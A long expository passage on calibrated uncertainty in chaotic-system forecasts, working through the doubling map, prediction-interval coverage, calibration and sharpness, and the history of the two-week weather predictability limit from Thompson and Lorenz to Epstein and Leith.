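# Calibrated forecast uncertainty in chaotic systems: error growth, predictability limits and interval coverage over long horizons

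## What an honest forecast of a chaotic system looks like

A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, but small differences between two of its states grow, on average, exponentially. The atmosphere is the best-known example, but some very simple equations behave the same way, as do the orbits of the planets over millions of years. Forecasters never know the present state of such a system exactly, so a single predicted value becomes less useful the further ahead they look. They can still forecast honestly by giving a range as well as a value and widening the range with the lead time (also called the horizon), the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it concerns.

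A forecaster has to decide how fast the range should widen and when it should stop widening. The mathematics of chaos describes how errors grow, and statistics provides ways to check stated ranges against what happened. Most of the evidence comes from weather, because forecasts of a chaotic system have been scored for longer there than in any other field. But the basic ideas are easier to see in an example small enough to work by hand.

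### States, errors and rates

The state of a system is the full list of numbers that determine what it does next. A pendulum needs two, its angle and its angular velocity. A weather model needs one for every variable at every point of its grid. *Predictability and Chaos* (Smith, 2003) put the total at over ten million for the operational models of the time. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through. In a deterministic system, each state determines all the later ones.

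Now take two states a tiny distance δ₀ apart and follow both. For a pendulum the gap grows slowly, if at all. In a chaotic system it grows exponentially on average, while the motion as a whole stays within bounds. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate of that growth:

λ = lim (t→∞) lim (δ₀→0) (1/t) ln(δₜ/δ₀)

The order of the two limits matters, as Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, point out. The motion is bounded, so a gap of any fixed size must eventually stop growing, and anyone who let the time run to infinity first would get zero for every system. The exponent therefore describes infinitesimal errors over infinite times. (Forecasters have finite errors and finite times, and growth in most systems is faster from some states than from others, so the average can mislead badly about any one forecast.)

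The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. The doubling time is how long an error takes to double, which is ln 2/λ for steady exponential growth.

Chaos limits how well people can predict a system, but the system is still deterministic. Caprara and Vulpiani quote a 1986 lecture in which the mathematician James Lighthill apologised, on behalf of his profession, for having misled the public about the determinism of Newton's laws. They think he confused determinism, which concerns how a system behaves, with predictability, which concerns what people can work out about it.

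Smith reports a proof that better observation cannot entirely remove the starting error. Even with a perfect model and a record of imperfect observations going back forever, the forecaster would be left with a set of states they could not tell apart.

### The doubling map

The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, also called Bernoulli's shift, doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4. It helps to picture the line from 0 to 1 as a circle, because a point just below 1 and a point just above 0 are neighbours.

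In binary, each step moves the binary point one place to the right and deletes the digit that crosses it. Two starting values that agree in their first M digits share one fewer of those digits after each step, and none after M steps. Any error therefore doubles in exactly one step, wherever it is on the circle, and the Lyapunov exponent is λ = ln 2, about 0.69 per step.

Suppose an instrument shows that the start lies between 0.300000 and 0.300001, a range of width one millionth, and gives no reason to favour any point within it. The forecaster wants a 90% prediction interval for each later step. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, defines such an interval as a pair of limits between which a future value should lie with a stated probability. (He keeps the term "confidence interval" for something else, an estimate of a quantity that is fixed but unknown.)

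The possible states after five steps run from 0.600000 to 0.600032. All are equally likely, so the forecaster trims 5% from each end and reports the rest as a 90% interval. The possible states run from 0.2 to about 0.201 after ten steps, and from 0.4 to about 0.433 after fifteen. This range doubles in width at each step, so it covers just over half the circle after nineteen steps and all of it after twenty.

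The interval stops widening at this point. The correct 90% interval now covers about 90% of the circle, and it covers the same share at steps 21, 30 and 1,000. At this stage, called saturation, the forecast is no closer to the truth than a random state of the system would be. Every point x has exactly two predecessors, x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and the probability density at x after a step is the average of the densities at those two points before it, so repeated steps flatten any bump. Caprara and Vulpiani show that the density tends to the same uniform one whatever the width of the starting range. The width affects only how long the flattening takes, and that time varies with the logarithm of the width.

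Meteorologists use "climatology" to mean both the long-run distribution of a quantity and the forecast that states that distribution. For London in July it would be the record of past Julys, and for the doubling map it is the uniform distribution on the circle. Weather centres now represent uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. According to Smith, any finite ensemble also eventually becomes indistinguishable from a random draw from climatology.

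Forecasters who rely on a single model run eventually do worse than if they always forecast the climatological average. According to ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, part of the user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the error of a single run levels off at the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. ECMWF (2015) puts this level 41% above the error of the climatological forecast. The ratio is the square root of two because the run and the truth have become independent draws, so the variance of their difference is twice the variance of one. The doubling map gives the same ratio if one treats x as an ordinary number from 0 to 1. A single run past step 20 has a root-mean-square error of about 0.41, compared with 0.29 for always forecasting 0.5.

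### How far ahead

If an error starts at size δ and grows as e^(λt), it reaches a tolerance Δ, the largest error the user can live with, when δe^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives the standard formula for the horizon of a forecast:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

With δ at one millionth and a tolerance of a tenth of the circle, T is about 16.6 steps for the doubling map. Raising the tolerance to the whole circle increases T to 19.9 steps, the saturation time found above.

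The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurement. If errors double at each step, an instrument ten times as precise adds ln 10/ln 2, or about 3.3, steps to the horizon, however precise the instrument already was. To extend the horizon from 20 steps to 40, the forecaster would have to measure the initial state about a million times more precisely.

Finding an exact solution to the equations does not help either. In *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025) study the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), which has the same exponent as the doubling map and is one of the few chaotic systems with an explicit formula that gives the state at step n directly. They prove that a computer working to m decimal digits can use the formula for (m − k) log₂ 10 steps and still get k digits right. With sixteen digits, and only one needing to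 be correct, that is about 50 steps. The formula contains the factor 2ⁿ, which multiplies the rounding error in the starting value just as n separate steps would. They also show that computing the closely related tent map in exact fractions gives a trustworthy simulation of any length, but this does not remove the measurement error in the starting value of a real forecast.

Angelidis and colleagues also repeat a common rule of thumb that nobody can predict usefully beyond two or three Lyapunov times. Under the formula, the limit depends on how precisely the instruments measure the starting state. The 16.6 steps above amount to 11.5 Lyapunov times. The limit is two or three Lyapunov times only when the starting error is roughly between a seventh and a twentieth of the tolerance.

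The formula assumes that the error grows at the long-run average rate from this particular start over this particular stretch of time. It also assumes that the error stays small enough, all the way up to Δ, for the mathematics of infinitesimal errors to apply, and that the model is perfect, so that the starting error is the only error. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive the formula in their long review, *Predictability*, and then call it too naive for any realistic system because the first two assumptions fail. The doubling map is unusual in meeting all three conditions almost perfectly, because it stretches every error by the same factor everywhere until the error fills the circle. It is therefore useful for learning the formula, but a poor guide to how well the formula works elsewhere.

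### Two rules that fail

Many forecasters widen their intervals by the square root of the lead time. This is correct for a random walk, a quantity that takes an independent random step in each period. As Nau (2014) explains in *Notes on the random walk model*, the variances of independent steps add, so after k steps the variance is k times that of one step and the standard deviation is √k times as large. For the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro, which moved by about three quarters of a cent on a typical day, the rule gives a 95% interval from 1.350 to 1.486 four weeks ahead. The rule can also work over much longer spans. Lunsford and West (2024) tested forecasting models on long annual records of ten economic variables from several countries. For the variables that seemed to wander without a fixed average, random-walk intervals were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years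 ahead, but no model they tested was reasonably well calibrated at 50 years.

In the doubling map, each step multiplies the existing error instead of adding to it in this way. Suppose a forecaster starts with the correct interval, 0.9δ wide, and widens it to 0.9δ√(n+1) after n steps. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, should stay at 90% but falls to 64% after one step. At step 5 the interval is 2.2 millionths wide and the possible states spread over 32 millionths, so the interval contains about 7% of outcomes. Fitting the rule to the correct one-step interval, as a practical forecaster might, raises coverage at step 5 only to about 13%.

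The opposite mistake is to keep widening the interval forever because errors grow exponentially. A forecaster who doubles the interval at every step is right for 20 steps. At step 21 the interval is nearly twice as long as the circle, and by step 30 it is 966 times as long. An interval longer than the circle contains every outcome, so the user learns only that the state will be somewhere on the circle.

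| Step | Correct 90% interval (share of circle) | Coverage, square-root rule | Width, endless doubling | Coverage, endless doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000009 | 90% | 0.0000009 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.0000018 | 64% | 0.0000018 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.000029 | 7% | 0.000029 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.00092 | 0.3% | 0.00092 | 90% |
| 15 | 0.029 | 0.01% | 0.029 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.90 | under 0.001% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 21 | 0.90 | under 0.001% | 1.9 | 100% |
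| 30 | 0.90 | under 0.001% | 966 | 100% |

Chatfield finds that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice, because forecasters judge a model's accuracy by how well it fits past data, and models nearly always do worse on new data. The model may be wrong, or the world may have changed since the data were collected.

Catching either mistake takes many forecasts, because whether one outcome falls inside a 90% interval proves little. Following one forecast through all its lead times helps less than one might hope, since the results can depend on each other. In the doubling map, a run that starts in the outer tenth of the initial range falls outside every correct 90% interval up to step 20, and any other run falls inside all of them, so the 21 intervals from one run amount to a single trial. The forecaster has to make forecasts from many different starts and count the hits at each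 lead time separately. Pooling the lead times can hide errors, since a rule that covers 80% of outcomes early on and 100% later can average 90%.

### Calibrated and uninformative

Suppose now that a forecaster passes this test, with 90% coverage at every lead time. How much does the forecaster know? Possibly nothing.

Suppose a forecaster never looks at the instrument and gives the same interval, 0.05 to 0.95, for every start and every step. Over many starts, the doubling map spends 90% of its time in that interval, so the coverage is 90% at step 0, step 5 and step 1,000. This is the climatological forecast, and it is calibrated at every horizon. The 90% applies only to all the cases taken together. Someone who saw the instrument would know that the step-0 interval was certain to succeed if the reading was 0.300000 and certain to fail if it was 0.970000. In lecture slides from IRI, a climate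 research institute at Columbia University, the corresponding example is a forecaster who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads and is therefore reliable (another word for calibrated) but "not so interesting".

Statisticians therefore look for sharpness as well as calibration. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with frequency p, and sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast such as climatology. Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so any forecaster can achieve it by stating narrow intervals, as the square-root rule does. It is useful only if the forecasts are also calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to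 calibration.

They also show how completely a calibration test can miss the difference. In their simulation, a computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, to stand for everything that anyone could know about the present. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and states exactly that second distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the correct long-run record. After 10,000 rounds they checked at which percentile of each forecast the outcome had fallen. For a calibrated forecaster those percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and for both of these forecasters they did. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's about 4.7, but the histogram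 of percentiles contains no trace of that. (Formal scores that reward calibration and sharpness together do pick it up.)

In the doubling map the two intervals differ far more in width at first, and the ratio between their widths halves at each step until they match. At step 0 the forecaster with the instrument states an interval a million times narrower than that of the forecaster who takes no measurement. At step 10 it is about a thousand times narrower, and at step 19 about half as wide. From step 20 on, the instrument makes no difference, and both forecasters state an interval that covers nine tenths of the circle.

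## 1957 to 1969: the discovery that forecast errors double, and the argument for a finite limit

Early in the twentieth century, the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes described weather forecasting as working out the present state of the atmosphere from observations, then using the laws of motion to calculate what it would do next. There were few measurements over the oceans or high above the ground, but Bjerknes was optimistic about international observing programmes. His plan fitted the belief that a forecast will be acceptable at every future time if its starting error is below some threshold. Mu, Duan and Qin (2025) associate this belief with Newton and Laplace in *Disillusionment and rebirth of deterministic weather forecasting and climate prediction*.

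### Uncertain starting states

By 1956 a unit in the United States was making routine forecasts by computer. Tribbia (2017), in *Historical Review*, recounts that the meteorologist Philip Thompson noticed worse forecasts when reports from one weather ship, Ship P, were missing. This suggested that errors in the starting state could make a forecast considerably worse.

In 1957 Thompson published a calculation of what he called "inherent" error, the error that would remain even with perfect equations because forecasters reconstruct the starting state from measurements at a limited number of points. He derived an equation for how quickly a random error in the starting winds begins to grow. The rate depends on the size of the initial error, the difference in scale between the error patterns and the weather patterns, how strongly the wind changes with height, and how stable the air is. He found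 that in many winter situations the wind error would double in two days, and the forecast would be no better than guessing after about a week.

Thompson calculated that doubling the density of weather stations would almost eliminate the growth of inherent error over the first few days, so his limit of a week applied to the observing network of the 1950s. Another authority writing in 1957, whom the historian Spencer Weart quotes in *The Discovery of Global Warming*, was more pessimistic and argued that disturbances far too small to observe could grow into large weather systems within days, creating "an effective time barrier" for detailed prediction.

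### Lorenz's three equations

Neither calculation explained why errors had to grow. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a general reason in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (1963). He began by pointing out that irregular flow need not come from irregular forcing, such as heating that varies irregularly. Some scientists had attributed it to irregular forcing because, in a linear system with friction, steady heating eventually produces a steady response, and heating that varies in a regular cycle produces a regular cycle. That reasoning fails for fluids, whose equations are nonlinear because a moving fluid carries its own properties, such as heat, from place to place.

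His example was a drastically simplified model of a fluid layer heated from below:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the speed at which the fluid overturns, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking parts, and Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The heating is constant and nothing in the equations is random, but with σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3, the motion never settles down or repeats.

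Bounded motion that never repeats must be unstable, meaning that nearby states move apart. Because the motion is bounded, the system must eventually return very close to a state it has already visited. If nearby states stayed close together, the system would then keep roughly repeating its earlier behaviour. The weather does not repeat, and Lorenz (1982) later called this sufficient evidence that the atmosphere is unstable.

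This ruled out the old belief in a single threshold of precision, because no starting error is small enough for all future times. Mu and colleagues stress, however, that for any particular lead time, even a year, some starting error is small enough. Under the 1963 equations, a forecaster with good enough instruments could therefore make forecasts of any length, although each extra day requires more precision.

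In a 2007 interview reported in *Edward Lorenz Revisiting the Limits of Predictability and Their Implications* (Reeves, 2014), Lorenz recalled that his closest colleagues understood the implications at once. But they could not work out how many days ahead the weather could be predicted from three equations for a heated fluid. Lorenz (1965), in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, made a first attempt with a model that contained weather-like disturbances of three wavelengths. A typical observational error took from days to weeks to become intolerable, depending strongly on the initial weather pattern.

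### Five days and two weeks

The best-known number came from a 1966 report by a US National Academy of Sciences panel, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, on whether a worldwide observing experiment was feasible. The panel needed to know the furthest ahead that better observations could improve forecasts. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) re-examines the report and the experiments behind it.

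The experimenters used general circulation models, which simulate the whole planet's atmosphere. They ran a model once as a control and again with a slightly altered starting state, and tracked how the two runs diverged. In one set of runs, all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere was gone after 19 days if the alteration was random, after 26 if it was wave-shaped, and after 29 if it was confined to one place.

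The models also gave different doubling times. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, temperature errors of 0.1 and 0.02 degrees grew slowly for a month and then doubled every six or seven days. The simulated flow was almost periodic during that first month, and the panel did not think this resembled the real atmosphere. The model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a doubling time of five days. The panel relied mainly on this model and concluded that the limit was about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

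At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in fourteen days, or 2.8 doublings. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a forecast can last if its starting error is about a seventh of the size at which the forecast becomes useless. If errors kept doubling every five days, instruments ten times as precise would add nearly 17 days, so two weeks isn't a ceiling. The estimate also depends heavily on the doubling time. If errors doubled every two and a half days, the same sevenfold growth would take one week.

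Arakawa himself expected the two-week limit to vary with the season, the region, the height above the ground and the size of the weather system. "To me, there is no reason that it is a fixed number", he said later.

Other groups repeated the experiment. Warren Washington ran it on the model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and showed Charney the results. In UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, he recalls that the error levelled off after three to four weeks, and that the group announced a theoretical limit to weather forecasts "with caution". All these experiments had the same weakness because they measured how fast two runs of a model separate. If errors grew more slowly in the model than in the real atmosphere, the atmosphere would become unpredictable sooner than the experiments indicated.

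### Look-alike weather

In 1969 Lorenz published an estimate of error growth that did not depend on a model. He searched weather records for analogues, pairs of dates on which the atmosphere looked much the same. One state in each pair can be treated as the truth and the other as a slightly wrong analysis of it, so the rate at which they diverge shows how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere.

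Lorenz had five years of twice-daily data on the heights of three pressure surfaces at 1,003 points across the Northern Hemisphere. He compared every pair of states from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other, and treated the weighted root-mean-square height difference between them as the error. He found many mediocre analogues, or pairs of similar states, but no good ones. The differences between the most similar pairs took about eight days to double.

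Eight days is not the doubling time of a small error, because these errors were already large, and growth slows as errors approach saturation. To estimate how small errors would behave, Lorenz assumed that the error E follows a quadratic law:

dE/dt = aE − bE²

The first term gives exponential growth, and the second slows it until the error stops growing at E = a/b. With this correction, very small errors would double in about two and a half days, half the time Charney's panel had used.

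The estimate of two and a half days depends mostly on the correction. If the quadratic law holds, a doubling time of eight days instead of two and a half means that Lorenz's best pairs were already about two thirds of the way to saturation, so he had no data on small errors. Shen and colleagues report that Smagorinsky raised this problem in 1969, noting that the historical record was too short to contain close analogues. Smagorinsky's own experiments had led him to a predictability limit of at least three weeks.

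An MIT thesis that Lorenz supervised, *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, tried the same method on fluid in a laboratory tank, using a hundred photographs of the flow. It also found many mediocre analogues but no good ones. The smallest differences doubled in 6.6 of the tank's "days", and applying the quadratic law reduced this to 1.7. The method evidently works in much the same way on a different fluid, but both results depend on the same assumption.

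### Why smaller errors might stop helping

Under all of these estimates, a forecaster could keep extending the forecast by reducing the starting error. If errors double every two and a half days, each halving of the starting error adds another two and a half days. In a second 1969 paper, *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz argued that some fluids behave differently. Two almost identical states would become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, and reducing the initial difference would not lengthen that time.

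The argument depends on small motions in the atmosphere changing much faster than large ones. A gust lasts for seconds, a thunderstorm for an hour or so and a large depression for days. If a forecast starts with errors only in the smallest eddies, its prediction of those eddies quickly becomes worthless. They push on eddies twice their size, so the forecast soon gets the larger ones wrong too, and then the next size up, until the error reaches the largest weather patterns.

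Lorenz quantified this with a model of 21 scales, each half the size of the one before, from 40,000 km (about the circumference of the Earth) down to 38 metres. He placed a small error in the smallest scale and calculated when the error at each of the other scales would saturate. The table below shows some of his results, as reproduced by Mu and colleagues. The last column gives the difference between each scale's saturation time and that of the scale half its size.

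| Wavelength | Error saturates after | Time since the half-size scale saturated |
|---|---|---|
| 38 m | 2.9 minutes | – |
| 1.2 km | 13 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 39 km | 2.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 2,500 km | 1.8 days | 0.7 days |
| 5,000 km | 3.2 days | 1.4 days |
| 10,000 km | 5.6 days | 2.4 days |
| 20,000 km | 10.1 days | 4.5 days |
| 40,000 km | 16.8 days | 6.7 days |

The last few steps take up most of the 16.8 days. Lorenz noticed that each step took roughly 0.63, or 2^(−2/3), times as long as the next. In the early 1970s the American meteorologist Douglas Lilly found the same factor in the theory of turbulence.

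Lilly's version uses the turnover time, the time an eddy takes to move a distance equal to its own size. Write k for the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and E(k) for the energy spectrum, which describes how the kinetic energy of the flow divides among the wavenumbers. Eddies near wavenumber k have a size of about 1/k and a speed of about √(kE(k)). Dividing size by speed gives the turnover time:

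τ(k) ∼ k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

In three-dimensional turbulence the spectrum has a slope of −5/3, meaning that E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3). Then τ(k) is proportional to k^(−2/3). An eddy of half the size moves only about 20% more slowly, so it turns over in 0.63 of the time. If an error needs one turnover time to spoil each scale, the time it takes to climb from infinitely small eddies to the largest scale, whose turnover time is τ₁, is

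T = τ₁(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ₁/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ₁

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. If the longest step is 6.7 days, as in Lorenz's table, the sum is about 18 days. Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024) calculate in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* that all scales below 38 metres would together add about a minute and a half.

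Whether the sum is finite depends on the slope of the spectrum. If the slope is −3, an eddy of half the size also moves at half the speed, so eddies of every size have the same turnover time. The sum becomes τ₁ + τ₁ + τ₁ + … and grows without limit. Each time forecasters halved the size of the smallest eddies they could observe, they would gain the same extra forecast time, so in principle they could forecast as far ahead as they liked.

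### A ceiling, as opposed to ordinary chaos

In the doubling map, each tenfold cut in the starting error adds the same 3.3 steps to the forecast. In Lorenz's 1969 figures, the gains shrink as the errors are confined to smaller scales. Improving the observations so that errors remain only at scales below 39 km, rather than below 2,500 km, extends the forecast of the largest scale by about 1.7 days. Improving them by another factor of a thousand, down to 38 metres, adds about two hours.

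Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that this was what Lorenz meant by his famous image of a butterfly whose wings set off a tornado. Most people use "butterfly effect" for the sensitivity of any chaotic system to its starting state. Palmer and colleagues reserve "the real butterfly effect" for something much stronger, a complete loss of predictability within a fixed time, however small the starting error. In an ordinary chaotic system, the forecast error at any given lead time goes to zero as the starting error goes to zero. With the real butterfly effect there is a lead time beyond which it doesn't. (Mu and colleagues use the same phrase for another idea, that the limit varies from one weather event to the next.)

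Mathematicians have not proved that the atmosphere has a finite predictability limit. By the criterion of Palmer and colleagues, as Mu and colleagues summarise it, a fluid has no such limit if its equations have well-behaved, smooth solutions for all time. The 1963 Lorenz equations have such solutions, and so do the standard equations for a two-dimensional fluid with friction. Whether the equations for three-dimensional fluids also have them was still an open question when Mu and colleagues wrote in 2025, and there is a million-dollar prize for answering it.

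The infinite series is an idealisation, because friction smooths out eddies in air below roughly a millimetre and so ends the chain of scales. Errors smaller than that grow exponentially, as in ordinary chaos, so each tenfold cut in error extends the forecast by a fixed amount of time. But if the −5/3 slope held all the way down, each extension would be well under a second. Forecasts therefore have a practical time limit, whether or not a strict mathematical one exists.

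Lorenz's own calculations showed that, with a −5/3 spectrum, an error of a given absolute size harms a forecast about equally whether it starts in the smallest eddies or the largest weather patterns. The argument for a finite limit therefore doesn't make a disturbance as small as a butterfly's especially harmful. Forecasters always have proportionally small errors in the large patterns, and because those patterns contain far more energy, such errors can outweigh a proportionally large error in the eddies.

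### Objections to the 1969 model

The most common complaint about Lorenz's model is that he combined the wrong equation with the wrong spectrum. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) explain in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a −5/3 spectrum at the scale of large weather systems. Both theory and observation favour a −3 spectrum at that scale, which gives no finite limit on predictability.

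This weakens the model more than the conclusion. The atmosphere has a slope of about −3 only at the scale of highs and lows, and a slope of about −5/3 at smaller scales. An error still spreads through the small scales in a finite time. It then needs only a few more doublings in size, each taking about as long as the last, so the total time remains finite. Rotunno and Snyder rebuilt the model on different equations and, according to Mu and colleagues, again found a limit. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) presents calculations in which interactions among many scales improve the predictability of the largest ones, but these are for purely two-dimensional flow and are hard to apply to an atmosphere with thunderstorms.

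Shen and colleagues criticize the 1969 model more broadly. They point out that Lorenz's equations for error growth are linear, so the model is not chaotic, and that its results are numerically delicate. They also found that the steps in his table do not shrink by a constant factor. If the factor is written as 2^(−m), Lorenz's theory requires m to be 0.67 throughout, but the table gives values from 0.50 to 2.17, and nine of the nineteen are off by more than 15%. They conclude that turbulence theory does not explain Lorenz's numbers, and that neither Lorenz nor Lilly firmly established an upper limit.

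The irregular steps are a fair criticism of the match with Lilly's theory, but the limit remains finite because any positive m gives a finite sum. Without the one extreme value, the average m in their refit is about 0.74, which would lower the total from 2.7 to about 2.5 times the longest step.

Their other mathematical objection is less convincing. Lorenz and Lilly added up one turnover time for each halving of scale. Shen and colleagues show that adding up one for every whole-number wavenumber (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) instead gives an infinite sum, even with a −5/3 spectrum. In the public review of *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, an anonymous referee replied that the spacing can't be chosen freely, because the physics of turbulence works by ratios of scale. The referee seems to be right, since between wavenumbers 1,000 and 2,000 the alternative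 sum counts a thousand turnover times for a single doubling of scale. The referee added that, by the same method, energy would take infinitely long to pass from large eddies to the smallest, although experiments show that it gets there and turns into heat.

Shen and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that finding faults in the 1969 model does not mean the real atmosphere is predictable for longer. Other researchers have since measured the limit with far more detailed models. Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, call this limit "the predictability speed of light", but they question it based on results from learned models that lack the fast early growth of small errors.

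### Who set the limit at two weeks?

Many accounts credit Lorenz with the two-week limit. A Penn State news release says he first proposed it in the 1960s, and Mu and colleagues attribute it to his 1969 paper on many scales. Shen and colleagues show that the figure appeared three years earlier, in the report of Charney's panel, and that it came from the five-day error-doubling time of the Mintz–Arakawa model. They propose calling it the "Predictability Limit Hypothesis" and treating it like Moore's law, as a reasonable extrapolation from the models of the 1960s rather than a law of physics.

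Charney's panel did give a figure of two weeks, but it had only a growth rate, which cannot establish a finite limit on its own. Lorenz made the argument for a limit. His estimate of 16.8 days was close to the panel's figure partly by coincidence, since small errors doubled in two to three days in his model, compared with the panel's five.

Lorenz warned from the beginning that, given all the assumptions behind them, his figures "should not be regarded as the final word". In the 1970s and 1980s he returned to the same model and added a spectral gap, a range of scales with little energy. The gap slows the spread of errors to larger scales, and adding it raised the limit to about three weeks. In a passage that Shen and colleagues quote, he settled on an intrinsic range of "perhaps three weeks", admitted that he could not rigorously defend some of his assumptions, and said he was reluctant to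 name a maximum without a safety factor. In his account of the two-week limit in his 1993 book, *The Essence of Chaos*, he credited Charney's report and mentioned none of his own five papers from 1969.

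## 1969 to 1987: forecasting a distribution, and the first curves of error against lead time

In the paired model runs of the 1960s, nobody could tell in advance which run would be the accurate one. In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed forecasting the probabilities of all possible outcomes. His method treats the laws of the atmosphere as fully deterministic and only the starting state as uncertain.

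### A cloud of possible states

Picture each state that fits the observations as a point, and all of them together as a cloud that is densest around the likeliest states. Every point follows the same laws of motion, dx/dt = F(x), so the cloud drifts, stretches and folds. The total probability stays at one, which means that the density ρ at any place can change only when points flow in or out:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρF)

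The right-hand side is the net inflow. The same equation describes the density of a gas carried by wind. Meteorologists usually call the probability version the Liouville equation.

Nobody can compute the full probability distribution for a realistic weather model. Even for Lorenz's 28-variable model of 1965, with each variable divided into only ten ranges, a computer would have to store a density for each of 10²⁸ boxes. Epstein therefore followed only the means, variances and covariances of the variables. He considered an ordinary single forecast, which follows one state and ignores the spread around it, a very crude approximation to the same problem.

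The difficulty with his method is already visible in the third of Lorenz's 1963 equations, dZ/dt = XY − bZ. Averaged over the cloud, it becomes

d⟨Z⟩/dt = ⟨X⟩⟨Y⟩ + cov(X, Y) − b⟨Z⟩

where the angle brackets mean averages. A single run that starts from the average state leaves out the covariance of X and Y, so it drifts away from the mean of the cloud even if the model is perfect. To include the covariance, the forecaster needs another equation for how it changes, and that equation contains averages of products of three variables. The equations for those contain products of four, and so on without end.

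The forecaster has to cut the chain somewhere with an assumption. *Application of Stochastic Dynamic Prediction to Real Data*, a 1977 test of the method on atmospheric observations, discarded the third-order terms. This in effect treats the cloud as symmetrical, which is reasonable while the cloud is small. In Lorenz's three-variable system, however, the state circles one of two centres and switches between them irregularly. A cloud can therefore split in two, and a mean and a variance then describe it badly.

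The number of equations is also a problem. A model with N variables has N(N + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or 406 for the 28-variable model and about fifty trillion for one with ten million variables. Du et al. (1997) call the method impractical except for very low-order models. According to Lewis's *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (2014), Epstein developed the method well before computers were powerful enough for the alternative that weather centres now use.

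### Leith's random sample

That alternative is the ensemble. In 1974 Cecil Leith studied Monte Carlo forecasting, which draws M starting states at random from the cloud and runs the ordinary model from each. It takes M times as much computation as one forecast, however many variables the model has, and requires no assumption about third-order terms.

Leith also worked out how accurate the average of the runs should be. Suppose that at some lead time the forecast distribution has mean μ and variance σ². In a perfect ensemble, the M runs and the real outcome y are all independent draws from that distribution. The average of the runs, x̄, differs from μ with variance σ²/M, as the average of any M independent draws would. The outcome differs from μ with variance σ². These two differences are independent, so their variances add:

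E[(x̄ − y)²] = σ²/M + σ² = (1 + 1/M)σ²

For a single run the mean squared error is therefore 2σ². With eight runs it falls to 1.125σ², so the root-mean-square error is 6% above its minimum, σ. With fifty runs it is within 1% of that minimum. Leith concluded that as few as eight runs might be enough to estimate the mean, but that estimating the size of the forecast error would probably take more.

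At long lead times the forecast distribution becomes climatology, and σ becomes the climatological standard deviation, s. The error of a single run then levels off at √2 s, and the error of a large ensemble's mean levels off at s. A correct interval also levels off at a width set by s rather than √2 s, because outcomes vary around the climatological mean with standard deviation s.

A forecaster with only one run can still avoid the extra error by pulling the forecast towards the climatological mean. If the run and the outcome have a correlation of r, the run has a mean squared error of 2s²(1 − r). Multiplying the run's departure from the climatological mean by r reduces this to s²(1 − r²). The adjustment makes little difference early on, when r is close to one, but by the time r reaches zero it has turned the forecast into the climatological mean. Leith included a regression step of this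 kind in his analysis.

### A hundred days of European forecasts

By the end of 1980 ECMWF was making daily forecasts up to ten days ahead. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, realised that the archived forecasts could serve as a predictability experiment. The analysis for a given day (the centre's best estimate of the actual state) differs slightly from the previous day's forecast for that day, and the centre had run its model onwards from both. The difference between the four-day and five-day forecasts for the same date is therefore the distance between two model runs four days after they started from slightly different states.

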